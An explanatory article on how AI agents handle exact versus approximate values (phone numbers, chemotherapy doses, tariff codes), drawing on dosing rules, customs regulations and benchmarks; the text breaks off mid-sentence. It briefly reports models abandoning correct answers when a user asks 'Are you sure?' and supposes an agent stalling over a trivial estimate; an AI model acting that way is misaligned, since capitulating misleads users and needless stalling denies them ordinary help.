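# When AI agents accept an approximate answer where an exact one is required

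## What exact and approximate answers are, and how agents confuse them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can place an order, make a phone call or fill in a patient's record, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only describe how. Most of these jobs consist mainly of entering specific values, such as a time, a phone number or the amount of a drug. Some of these values are still usable when they are roughly right, but others must be exact, and agents sometimes confuse the two.

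An agent works for an invented company that delivers chemotherapy to patients at home, following English dosing rules and US customs rules. The agent tells a patient that the nurse will arrive at about 2:40, and the nurse arrives at 2:55. It calls another patient to confirm an appointment but dials 555-0134 instead of 555-0143, the number on record. It calculates a dose by multiplying a patient's body surface area, 1.4 square metres, by 135 milligrams per square metre. The result is 189 mg, but the agent enters 198 mg. On the customs declaration for a new delivery van, it enters tariff code 8703.23.00, when the correct code is 8704.31.00.

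All four entries are slightly wrong, but only the errors in the phone number and the tariff code cause problems. The nurse's arrival time is close enough, and so is the dose, even though its last two digits are swapped, just as they are in the phone number. The phone call reaches a stranger, who may now hear about someone else's cancer treatment. The wrong tariff code cuts the duty on the van from 25% of its value to 2.5%, so on a $30,000 van the company pays $750 when it owes $7,500.

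### How a written value becomes an action

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, and on its own the model produces only text. In *Are better models better?* (2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans separated the tasks people give these models into those with better and worse answers and those where an answer is either right or wrong. Writing advertising copy is a task of the first kind, and finding a census figure is one of the second. Models have improved a great deal since Evans wrote, but the distinction still holds because it depends on the task.

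Tools turn a model into an agent. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts agents with workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of steps beforehand. In an agent, the model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. This makes it harder to ensure that values are exact, because nobody has specified in advance when a particular number will appear and need checking.

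The model makes a phone call by asking the developer's software to dial. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains the mechanism. The developer gives the model a description of each available tool and its inputs. A phone tool might take one input, the number. To call somebody, the model writes a *tool call*, which is a request for a program to carry out, with the tool's name and a value for each input. The developer's software reads the request, dials whatever number it contains and sends back a result, perhaps "call connected". The model reads the result, then writes another tool call or stops.

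That loop doesn't require a person to see the number before the phone rings. Anthropic also gives developers a "tool runner", which executes each tool when the model calls it. When a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search does, it has usually finished by the time the developer sees the request. A developer can add a pause for human approval, but it isn't there by default.

The tool's description provides a limited check in the loop, because it can specify the format of the inputs, such as a string of digits. But a wrong phone number has as many digits as the right one, so it passes. The result is little help either, because "call connected" looks the same whether the patient or a stranger has picked up.

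Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft email can see a mistake and fix it before sending, but an agent with an email tool sends the email itself, without that check. Anthropic lists sending messages and updating records among the reasons to use tools, and consumer products now go further. An October 2026 article in the Observer described Meta's personal agent, Muse, as able to shop, book travel, send emails and make payments.

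### Identifiers, quantities and category codes

The *tolerance* of a task is how far a value may deviate from the correct one. A value is an *exact value* if deviating beyond a stated limit makes the result wrong. The limit can be zero, but it doesn't have to be, so a dose that may vary by up to 6% is also an exact value. A *near miss* is a value that resembles the correct one but lies outside the tolerance. The nurse's arrival time had no stated limit, so "about 2:40" was just an estimate that turned out to be 15 minutes too early.

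An *identifier* is a string that picks out one person, account or thing, such as a phone number, order code or bank account number. The subscriber at 555-0134 is no more like the patient at 555-0143 than any other subscriber is, so a call to a nearly correct number does not partly succeed. It may not fail visibly either, because the wrong number may belong to someone else. The Federal Communications Commission's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* reports that carriers had assigned 53.1% of all American phone numbers to end users by the end of 2024. If misdialled calls are spread evenly across the available numbers, which is only a rough assumption, about half of them would go to a number that belongs to someone.

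With quantities, by contrast, a small deviation usually makes a small difference to the result. English hospitals used to prepare each patient's chemotherapy dose to the calculated milligram. Now they group the calculated doses into bands and give everyone in a band the same amount, which is called dose banding. NHS England (2016), in its guide to the banding tables, limits the difference to 6% of the calculated dose for traditional drugs and 10% for monoclonal antibodies, unless clinicians have specifically agreed otherwise beforehand. In one of its examples, every calculated dose from about 1,802 mg to about 2,011 mg becomes 1,900 mg.

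This is why the agent's slip did no harm. For a patient of 1.4 square metres at 135 mg per square metre, the table in the guide gives 198 mg, which is 4.8% more than the calculated 189 mg. A hospital following the table would have given 198 mg on purpose. Banding lets pharmacies keep ready-made doses, and it reduces waste and waiting. The *Position statement* from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, cites a clinical consensus that banding does not affect how well chemotherapy works, how toxic it is or how patients fare. NHS England's *Systemic anti-cancer therapies (SACT) dose banding* calls it the standard of care for adults. None of this carries over to other drugs or patients, so somebody has to set each tolerance for its own task.

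A *category code* assigns a thing to a class, and the class determines which rule applies. Tariff codes are a clear example. *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (Wallach, 2019) concerned the classification of one model of van, the Ford Transit Connect. US Customs had classified it under 8704.31.00, as a cargo vehicle, at a 25% duty. Ford wanted 8703.23.00, under the heading for vehicles designed mainly to carry people, at 2.5%. (Those are the rates at issue in the case; later duties may be added to them.) The two headings are adjacent in the schedule, but there is no intermediate duty for a declaration that is partly correct.

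Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle claims over these vans, according to the US Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* (2024). The government alleged that Ford had fitted sham rear seats to pass cargo vans off as passenger vehicles, and had understated the value of some of them. The case did not involve a typing error, and no court determined liability, but it gives some idea of how much money can depend on the fourth digit of a code.

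Accounting also uses category codes. The Observer article, which comes from inside Campfire, a company that builds AI for accounting, compares categorising expenses with writing sales emails. A model can write five different versions of a sales email, and all five may be useful. If it has to categorise the same Uber ride 500 times, the company generally wants the same answer each time, because the results feed its ledger and its audit. Campfire has a product to sell, but the comparison is sound. If a ride is filed under the wrong category, the accounts are wrong even when the ride and its price are recorded correctly.

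A wrong identifier makes the agent act on the wrong person or thing, while a wrong category code makes it apply the wrong rule to the right one. The wrong category code is often still a valid code, so the system accepts the form.

### Distance on the page and distance in consequence

How wrong a value looks doesn't reliably show whether it is acceptable. The invented agent's intended dose is 189, and the limit on error is 6%. Swapping the last two digits gives 198, which is within the limit, but swapping the first two gives 819, more than four times the intended dose. Changing only the middle digit can give 169, a near miss that looks closer to 189 than 198 does but is 10.6% too low.

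Even when two doses are numerically equal, the way they are written can affect what the patient receives. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) keeps a list of dose notations that people have misread, drawn from reports of harmful or potentially harmful errors. Staff have missed the decimal point and read "1.0 mg" as 10 mg and ".5 mg" as 5 mg. Writing 1 as 1.0 doesn't change its value, but it can lead to a tenfold overdose. Staff have also read "4U" (four units) as 40, and "propranolol20 mg" as 120 mg because the last letter of the drug's name ran into the dose and looked like a 1.

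Numbers that look different can also lead to the same dose. Calculated doses of 1,803 mg and 2,010 mg differ in every digit, but under the banding table both patients receive 1,900 mg.

People who build or judge agents can't rely on a general measure of similarity. A program that counted differing characters would accept the misdialled phone number as nearly perfect and reject two doses that amount to the same treatment. Percentage differences work for doses but are meaningless for phone numbers, since 555-0134 differs from 555-0143 by a tiny fraction of a percent. Whether a deviation matters depends on what the value is for, which can't be determined from the digits alone.

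### Writing a wrong value and accepting one

An agent can go wrong with an exact value in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is a *value error*, which arises when the agent writes a wrong value. For example, a patient's record has the phone number 555-0143, but the agent writes 555-0134 into the tool call.

An agent makes an *acceptance error* when it treats a wrong or unchecked value as good enough to use. Suppose the agent needs to call a patient's clinic but doesn't have the number. It searches the web, finds the number of a clinic with the same name in the next town, copies it correctly and dials. Its mistake was using the number without checking that it belonged to the patient's clinic.

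Because the definition says "unchecked", the agent would have made an acceptance error even if the number had happened to belong to the right clinic. The 198 mg dose was also right only by luck. The agent never consulted the banding table; it garbled a multiplication, and the result happened to match. Anyone judging the agent by that day's outcome would give it credit for a dose it had no grounds to enter.

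Evans asked a ChatGPT model of the time how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. The model gave a specific but wrong number without a source. When Evans pointed it to the census, it gave a different wrong number, this time with sources. The error bothered him less than having no way to spot it without doing the whole lookup himself. He did the lookup, so the wrong figures went no further. An agent that had pasted either figure into a report without checking it would have added an acceptance error to the value error.

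Why agents write values that are slightly off, and why they then let such values through, are separate questions with partly separate answers.

### Asking for exactness where an estimate would do

The opposite mistake, which people made long before agents existed, is to insist on more precision than the task needs. *How to calculate the dose of chemotherapy*, a 2002 article for clinicians, compares prescribing 305 mg of the drug paclitaxel with prescribing 300 mg. The doses differ by less than 2%, while the speed at which patients clear a drug from the body varies at least fourfold. A formula based on body surface area cannot account for most of that variation, so calculating the dose to the last milligram adds no useful information. It may also mean opening an extra vial for a few drops. The article recommends rounding liberally.

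An agent can inconvenience people by insisting on an exact answer where an approximate one would do. The first patient wants to know when the nurse will arrive only to decide whether there is time to go to the shops. If the delivery company's agent has been told to be exact about everything, it might refuse to give a time until it has checked the traffic and rung the nurse twice. Or it might say 2:43, which sounds more reliable than "about 2:40" but isn't. Each extra question takes up somebody's time, and people who have to approve forty trivial values in a morning may not look closely at the forty-first, which could be a dose.

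## Deciding how exact each value must be

Before an agent starts work, its builder has to decide how exact each value must be, because nobody may be watching when the agent fills it in. The builder writes a short specification for each value, stating its tolerance, where it must come from, and what the agent does if it can't get it. Most of the specification comes from answering five questions.

### Five questions about each value

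Checking whether a rule already sets the tolerance is the quickest step. If a law, a professional body or the organisation's own policy has set a number, the builder uses that number. For example, NHS England sets a 6% limit for traditional chemotherapy. If a builder thought 8% was harmless and programmed the agent to allow it, the agent would break the rule for some patients.

If no rule sets the tolerance, the kind of value gives a starting point. Identifiers and category codes get a tolerance of zero. Quantities and times can have more, and the remaining questions help decide how much.

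How exact a value must be depends partly on whether a slightly wrong one would be rejected or would match another valid value. Some errors are returned to the sender. For example, US customs rejects an entry for goods under an antidumping order (extra duty on imports sold unfairly cheaply) if the case number is missing, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. But a wrong phone number or tariff code may be a valid one for someone or something else, so the sender may never learn of the error.

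How exact a value must be also depends on who or what uses it next. A patient told that the nurse will arrive at "about 2:40" allows some leeway, but a program that receives 14:40 treats it as exact. If the program unlocks the front door only from 14:40 to 14:50, a nurse who arrives at 14:55 can't get in.

The last question is whether anyone can undo the act. Nobody can take back an injected drug or a phone call to a stranger, but a customs entry is easier to correct. Under *Change in PSC Deadline*, a notice from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an importer can normally correct an entry electronically for 300 days, or until 15 days before the agency is due to finalise the duty, whichever comes first. This only helps if someone notices the error. CBP (2026) published a further notice about these corrections in July, so builders should look up the current limits.

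### When an estimate will do

An estimate will do when its expected loss is below the cost of getting the exact value. The expected loss is the sum, over all the ways the estimate could be wrong, of the probability of each error times the harm it would do:

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … < C

Here each p is a probability, each h is the corresponding harm, and C is the cost of getting the exact value, including any delay. *It's time to be right*, a 2026 talk from Amazon's cloud business, also sorts agents' defects by frequency and seriousness. It treats a sloppy summary of an email about a children's football league as acceptable because little depends on it.

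Suppose the delivery company's agent finds a patient's phone number in an old email, and 2% of such numbers are wrong. About 53% of wrong numbers reach a stranger, if the rough assumption about assigned numbers holds. Say each of those calls does $500 of harm, mostly through the breach of privacy, and each call to a dead line wastes $5 of time. Apart from the 53%, these figures are invented. The expected loss is 0.02 × (0.53 × $500 + 0.47 × $5), or about $5.35. Reading the number from the patient's record costs perhaps a cent, so the agent should read the record.

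That conclusion doesn't depend much on the 2%. The break-even error rate is the cost of the lookup divided by the average harm of a wrong number, or about one in 27,000 here. A builder who can't estimate the error rate can often still tell whether it is above or below the break-even rate.

If the record has no number, a staff member might spend five minutes ringing the hospital for it. CBP's *Supporting Statement Entry Summary* uses a labour cost of $36.57 an hour for people who file import forms, and at that rate the call costs $3.05. That is still less than $5.35, but if only 1% of the emailed numbers were wrong, the call would cost more than it saved.

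Suppose the estimate that the nurse will arrive at "about 2:40" is close enough 80% of the time, 15 to 30 minutes too early 15% of the time, which costs the patient $2 in waiting, and further off 5% of the time, which costs $10. The expected loss is $0.30 plus $0.50, or $0.80. Five minutes of staff time to call the nurse and check the traffic would cost $3.05, and would only produce a better estimate, since the exact time doesn't exist yet. The agent should therefore say "about 2:40" without checking further.

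Even for the same time, the answer changes if the nurse is carrying a $2,000 drug that expires at 3:10. A 5% chance of losing it adds $100 to the expected loss, so a phone call that lets the company send a nearer nurse becomes worth making.

The rule has a weakness when the company pays for the check and the patient bears the harm, because a builder who counts only the company's losses will set tolerances too loosely. Professional rules partly prevent this, because the person who gains from a shortcut doesn't set the tolerance.

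### Tolerances that pharmacists already write down

*Dose Rounding of Biologic and Cytotoxic Anticancer Agents* (Bott, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2017) sets out the position of the Hematology/Oncology Pharmacy Association, a US professional body. Under that position, pharmacists may round a cancer drug to the nearest vial size if the result stays within 10% of the prescribed dose. The paper argues that 10% is small compared with other dose changes. Doctors usually change a dose by 20% to 30% when a patient tolerates it badly, and early trials often raise doses in steps of 25% or more. This argument is indirect, and the paper acknowledges that few studies have checked whether rounding affects survival or the course of the disease.

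Their exceptions to the 10% tolerance matter as much as the tolerance itself. Patients with major organ dysfunction may be poor candidates for rounding up, and a hospital may want to round only down for patients whose dose has already been cut because of toxicity. The tolerance can therefore be 10% in both directions for one patient and 10% only downward for the next. Guidance on clinical trials also varies by country. Bott and colleagues warn that rounding could breach a trial's protocol, while NHS England wants banded doses for patients receiving standard treatment as part of a trial.

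The position statement includes model wording for a hospital policy, with blanks for the percentage and for the committee that approved it. Whoever rounds a dose records the original, the new dose, the percentage, their name and the date, so that a colleague can check the change. An agent can keep the same record. Bott and colleagues also recommend that software do the rounding where possible, because people can make mistakes when they retype a dose. *Financial Effect of Automated Chemotherapy Dose Rounding at an Academic Medical Center* (2025) describes a pilot of automated rounding with three expensive products. The pilot saved money and made technicians' preparation more accurate.

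Some hospitals round doses to a fixed increment instead of setting a percentage limit. Under Nebraska Medicine's *Antimicrobial Dose Rounding*, a 2015 policy, the ordering system rounds the antibiotic daptomycin to the nearest 50 mg, so a calculated 576 mg becomes 600 mg. A pharmacist may round other doses by up to 10% unless the prescriber has written "no dose rounding". Rounding to an increment can change a dose by more than 10%. For example, the system rounds vancomycin doses above 1,000 mg to the nearest 250 mg, so 1,120 mg becomes 1,000 mg, a cut of 10.7%. According to the policy, the system shows no warning when automatic rounding changes a dose by more than 10%. A builder who uses increments should have the software calculate the percentage change too.

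Small doses need finer rounding rules. King Edward Memorial Hospital's *Neonatal Medication Protocols* tell staff to write a newborn's dose of 0.13 mg as 130 micrograms or leave it unrounded. Rounding it to 0.1 mg would remove 23% of the drug. For older children, Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric dose-rounding recommendations will make e-prescribing safer* (2011) points doctors to published rounding tolerances for each of 102 common drugs.

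A patient's history can shrink a tolerance too. For *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care*, Roumeliotis, Pullenayegum and colleagues (2020) surveyed 44 Canadian intensive-care specialists in three rounds about when a dose counts as an error. For most drugs, the specialists agreed that a dose more than 10% outside the reference range was an error. For heparin, which prevents clotting, the upper limit fell from 10% to 1% if the child had previously bled because of the drug. They didn't agree on 7 of the 30 limits, so a builder can't assume that an accepted number exists. They agreed that an overdose caught before it reaches the patient is still an error.

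### One form, several tolerances

Each field in a document needs its own tolerance, as customs paperwork shows. Under the eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, an American exporter must give its employer number and a 10-digit commodity code in full. It reports the value of the goods to the nearest dollar and the quantity in whole units, so 8.4 tons becomes 8, a change of almost 5%. If the items in a container haven't been weighed separately, the exporter may estimate each item's shipping weight, but the estimates must add up to the container's actual weight.

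Extra precision can be a mistake. The U.S. Census Bureau's *What Difference Does a Couple of Cents Make?* (2010) explains that the export system doesn't accept cents and that an exporter who includes them has made a reporting error. An agent told to be as exact as possible would make the same error.

The eCFR's *Rounding of fractions* requires customs to calculate import duty on whole dollars, but cents count when the value determines the rate. Suppose one rate applies to goods worth up to $10 and a higher rate applies above that. Goods worth $10.40 should get the higher rate, but rounding them to $10 first would give them the lower one. The agent therefore has to choose the rate before it rounds.

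The customs rule for quantities also allows approximation where the error costs little, as the expected-loss rule does. Except for alcohol, customs rounds the quantity to a whole unit when the duty is $1 or less per unit, which changes the duty by at most 50 cents. Above $1 per unit, it uses the exact quantity to two decimal places.

A value may need to be exact down to its punctuation. In its instructions for the import entry form, CBP (2012) tells filers to keep the decimal points in the 10-digit tariff code, whereas exporters must leave them out. It also requires the leading zeros in an entry number. Software that stores the entry number as a numeric value may drop those zeros, so a builder should store identifiers and codes as text.

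### Where approximate values are good enough

Honeycomb sells software for investigating faults through telemetry, the measurements that computer systems record about themselves. Its paper *Fast and Close to Right* (2025) describes two sets of tests. In one, models read a table of results and answered simple questions, such as how many more requests the busiest web address had received than the second busiest. Depending on the model, 55% to 90% of the answers were right. In the other, an agent with search tools almost always found the cause of a known fault.

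Honeycomb's explanation is that the interesting readings are usually at least a hundred times larger than their neighbours, so a sum that is off by one doesn't hide them. The agent can also run another query when two results conflict. Honeycomb has a product to sell, and its demonstration data was cleaner than most customers' data, so the near-perfect score may not carry over to a real fault. The reasoning holds for values that only guide a search, but the same miscount of requests would make a customer's bill wrong.

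A coding agent can misquote the passage it is replacing and still make the right edit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that edits files by quoting the passage to replace and supplying new text. Models often misquote slightly, with an extra space or the wrong indentation. A tool that required an exact match would reject these edits, and Bui found that this requirement caused most of the agent's errors. OpenDev's tool therefore tries nine ways of matching the quotation, from exact to increasingly loose, and stops at the first that works.

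This is safe because the tool uses the agent's misquotation only to locate the passage, then returns and replaces the text actually in the file. The misquoted spaces therefore never enter the file. If the quotation fits more than one place, the tool reports an error and changes nothing. It also rejects the edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, and it keeps a backup. The edit tool of another coding agent, OpenCode, also fails on multiple matches, according to the tool description reproduced in *AT-AT* (2026).

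A single match can still be wrong, because if someone has deleted the intended passage, a loose matcher may select the only other passage that resembles it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, Hermes, accepts a similarity score as low as 0.50 in one matching step but requires 0.80 in another. The edit tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) returns the lines it changed, which gives the agent a chance to notice a misplaced edit. Matching doesn't check the new text, so if the agent writes a wrong number there, it goes into the file.

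Bui advises more broadly that a tool should correct for an agent's wording when the intent is clear and only the wording is off. With phone numbers, the intent is rarely clear from the digits, so a tool that "corrected" 555-0134 to the nearest number on file might reach the wrong patient. But the agent could ask for "the patient with the 2:40 appointment", and if exactly one record fits, software can copy the number from that record to the dialler.

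### A filled-in specification

For the invented delivery company, the specification might look like this. The customs column covers three fields because each has its own tolerance.

| | Phone number | Chemotherapy dose | Customs entry for a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of value | Identifier | Quantity | Category code (tariff code); quantities (value and weight) |
| Existing rule | Company policy | NHS England's banding tables | US import regulations and CBP's form instructions |
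| Tolerance | Zero | A dose listed in the table, within 6% of the calculated dose (10% for monoclonal antibodies) | Code: zero, all 10 digits. Value: nearest dollar, after choosing the rate. Weight: estimates allowed for each line, but the total must be the actual weight |
| What a near miss hits | Often a stranger | The right patient, with too much or too little drug | Often a valid code with a different duty |
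| Next user | Dialling software | Pharmacist, then nurse | Customs software |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Not once the nurse has given it | For a limited time, if someone notices |
| Required source | The patient's record | The banding table, using a dose calculated by software | Code: a customs specialist's written classification. Value: the invoice. Weight: shipping documents |
| If the source is missing | Don't dial; ask staff | Don't enter a dose; ask the pharmacist | Don't file; ask the specialist |

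The 6% in the dose column has to be labeled as a percentage of the calculated dose. Otherwise an agent could round a dose that somebody had already rounded. The patient with a calculated dose of 189 mg correctly receives 198 mg, but adding another 6% would bring the dose to about 210 mg, which is 11% above the calculated dose.

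## Why agents produce values that are slightly wrong

A language model can get a value wrong when it recalls it from training, copies it from the text in front of it, calculates it, or rewrites what a tool returned. The error rates differ a lot. For example, current models copy a short string almost perfectly, but their recall of a phone number that appeared once in their training text is close to a guess.

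### How training treats a wrong digit

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are chunks of a few characters. It might read 555-0143 as "555", "-", "014" and "3". To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, usually one of the most probable. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

In training, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it. Its penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, called the loss, over T tokens:

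L = −(1/T) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T]

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the true token. The loss doesn't depend on how far off a wrong number is. If the true dose is 189, favouring 198 over 819 doesn't lower the loss.

Averaging the loss over many tokens also hides errors in rare strings. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains one phone number of four tokens, and the model gives each of the four correct tokens a probability of 50%. It would write the whole number correctly only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Yet those four tokens would add less than 0.003 to the page's average loss, because the loss is averaged over all 1,000 tokens. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that training lowers the average error per token but doesn't guarantee that any particular long output is entirely right.

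Wrong values look right partly because models learn common formats better than rare details. The format of a phone number recurs throughout the training text, but one clinic's last four digits may appear once or never. A model that has to guess therefore tends to write a number of the right length with a believable area code.

### From one character to a whole string

Suppose a model writes each character of a string correctly with probability p, regardless of what happens at the others. The probability that the first two are both right is p × p, for the first three it is p × p × p, and for all n characters it is

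P = pⁿ

| Accuracy per character | All 10 characters right | All 1,000 characters right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 90.5% |

If an agent writes a hundred ten-digit phone numbers and gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, about one number in a hundred will be wrong, and the agent has a 37% chance of writing all hundred without an error. To have a 99% chance, it could make only about one error in 100,000 digits.

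The formula assumes independence, meaning that an error in one place has no bearing on errors elsewhere, and it treats every character as equally hard. Ordinary prose breaks both assumptions. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of its tokens depend on distant context. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest, which get easier as the text goes on. They replace pⁿ with

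P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the others. If k grows more slowly than n, long texts hold up far better than pⁿ predicts. The paper is a synthesis of other groups' results, and it acknowledges that nobody has measured all these quantities on one benchmark. It also offers little comfort about phone numbers, because grammar doesn't determine any of the digits. Every digit is a key token.

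Errors can also spread. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models an early error as more damaging the more strongly later tokens depend on it, and predicts on that basis that code will be more robust than poetry. When an agent copies a number, one wrong digit needn't affect the next, but in a long addition, a wrong carry can make the digits to its left wrong too.

### Recalling a value from training

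Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's mathematics implies that a model trained only to predict the next token will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Phone numbers are just as arbitrary. The limit doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know", and an agent can look the number up instead. But an agent with a search tool doesn't always use it, and then it relies on recall. This may have happened when Evans asked for the census figure for elevator operators. Few texts contain the exact figure, but many contain figures that look like it.

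### Copying a value from the context

Copying is much more reliable, because the correct characters are in the text the model is reading. Models seem to copy largely by finding where the last few characters they wrote occur in the source, then writing what follows them.

That method fails when many places look the same, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Copying Under Repetition*. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters with almost no errors. But when a string consisted of one repeated letter, or of runs averaging about 100 identical letters, they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 112 of its 500 repetitive strings.

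The cause may be how models track position. Guo and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, five standard designs correctly copied at most 26% of strings of one repeated letter on average. A design that recorded each letter's distance from the start of the string copied all of them.

Phone numbers and tariff codes are far too short for this failure. Given how matching works, a more likely one seems to be confusing similar numbers. An agent might have two patients' records open, with the phone numbers 555-0143 and 555-0134. The first five digits are the same, so the model needs another clue, such as the patient's name, to continue with the right number. The experiment didn't cover lists of similar numbers, so a builder whose agent handles them should test it on some.

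The older models that Haque and colleagues tested failed to copy long lists of numbers exactly. They gave 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a list of 100, 300 or 500 numbers and asked for Python code containing all of them. The numbers in their sample prompts have 28 digits each. A run was perfect if every number appeared exactly in the code. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs (41%) were perfect, and six of the models had no perfect runs. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect.

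The results of the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, don't fit pⁿ. All of its roughly 200 runs with 100 numbers were perfect, which would be unlikely if it failed more than about 1.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, at least 95% of its runs with 300 numbers should have been perfect, but none was. So a small, constant error rate can't explain the failures. More than half of all runs with 500 numbers contained none of the numbers, and gpt-oss-120b never got past 271. Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length cut some runs short, though they couldn't confirm it. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so a current one may do much better. Success on short lists didn't predict success on long ones, so it makes sense to test an agent on lists as long as the ones it will handle.

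Short strings can also be hard to reproduce if they don't resemble ordinary writing. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. One task was to reproduce nine characters, such as slashes, brackets, underscores and spaces. On average, the models got the string exactly right 37.0% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 75% of the time. By contrast, all the models added three numbers of up to three digits without error. Each model made only 20 attempts at each task.

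If errors were independent, 37% accuracy on nine-character strings would mean about 90% accuracy per character, and most wrong answers would be off by only one or two characters. Consistent with this, Belotti and colleagues report that the models tended to alter or reformat the strings silently, which produced near misses. The strings were shown as images, so some of the errors came from misreading, much as an agent on the phone can mishear a digit before copying it. Offering the models 50 cents per correct answer made no measurable difference across the eight tasks.

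An agent can also be given the wrong value and copy it exactly. Entrepreneur's *The Test Every Business Should Run Before Letting AI Calculate Prices* describes a chatbot at a Toronto BMW dealership that offered a man 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his car. The figure was the balance he owed on his loan, which the bot had received by mistake and passed on as a price. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after CBC News asked for comment.

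### Copying everything else in a document

When an agent rewrites a whole document to change one part, it also has to copy everything that should stay the same. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), of Microsoft Research, measured the damage to documents by asking a model to make an edit and then reverse it. In one case, the model split an accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A model that made no errors would reproduce the original ledger.

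They chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and ran 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Their software scored each document by comparing its content before and after the edits. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kg didn't, because the amount is the same.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus kept 73.1% and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%. These three models lost about 25% on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Seventeen models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

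The damage came in bursts. A 25% loss spread evenly would be about 1.4% per edit, but models got through some rounds almost without loss and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These large failures account for about 80% of the damage, so a few clean edits at the start are weak evidence that the next one will be clean. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which can be harder to notice. Someone who counts the entries in a ledger will notice a missing payment but may not notice a changed one.

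Giving four of the GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average. Three of the four still rewrote files by hand more than half the time, and the fourth, GPT 5.4, did so about half the time. Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and tasks that reorganise a whole document, so changing one phone number should be much safer. An edit tool like OpenDev's avoids most of this risk because it replaces only the quoted passage. The models are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept only 14.7%, against 71.5% for GPT 5.4, from March 2026.

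### Calculating a value

Without tools, a model's arithmetic gets worse as the numbers get longer. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but even the leading models can't solve five-digit ones unless they write out the steps.

Running code removes most of the difficulty of exact arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding two numbers and counted only exact answers as correct. Most of the models already made errors on 20-digit numbers. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or miscopying the program's answer.

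Models look much less accurate in tests by Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators. In the third round of its ORCA benchmark, as the company's contributor reports in Entrepreneur, ChatGPT 5.3 answered 48.4% of the calculation questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.2% and Grok 4.20 70.4%. The usual failures were arithmetic slips, rounding and wrong formulas. ChatGPT and Claude also changed a correct answer to a wrong one 60% to 65% of the time when a user asked "Are you sure?" The company tested the free versions of the models, and it has something to gain from showing that models calculate badly, because it now offers a tool that pairs a language model with its own calculation engine.

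These scores are a fair warning to anyone who takes a price or a dose from a free chatbot, but they are a poor guide to how accurately an agent that runs code will calculate, because it should make few arithmetic errors. Code is less help when the formula is wrong, because the program computes whatever formula it is given. It can't fix wrong inputs either. If the agent in the dose example enters a body surface area of 1.04 square metres instead of 1.4, the program does the arithmetic correctly and returns 140.4 mg, about a quarter less than the 189 mg the patient should get.

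### Rewriting a tool's result

After a tool returns a value, the model usually has to write it out again, either in its reply or in another tool call, as when a travel-booking agent copies a flight number from a search result into a booking. The copy is normally correct, but errors are more likely when the value is surprising, because the model's next token depends on patterns from training as well as on the text in its context. If most of the training text puts a company's share price near $180 and the tool returns $247.83, the model sometimes writes the familiar price instead.

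Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, built 750 traps of this kind in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each one, the model needs a tool to answer the question, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably met in training. A fixed rule and two language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. The 19 models in the main comparison were:

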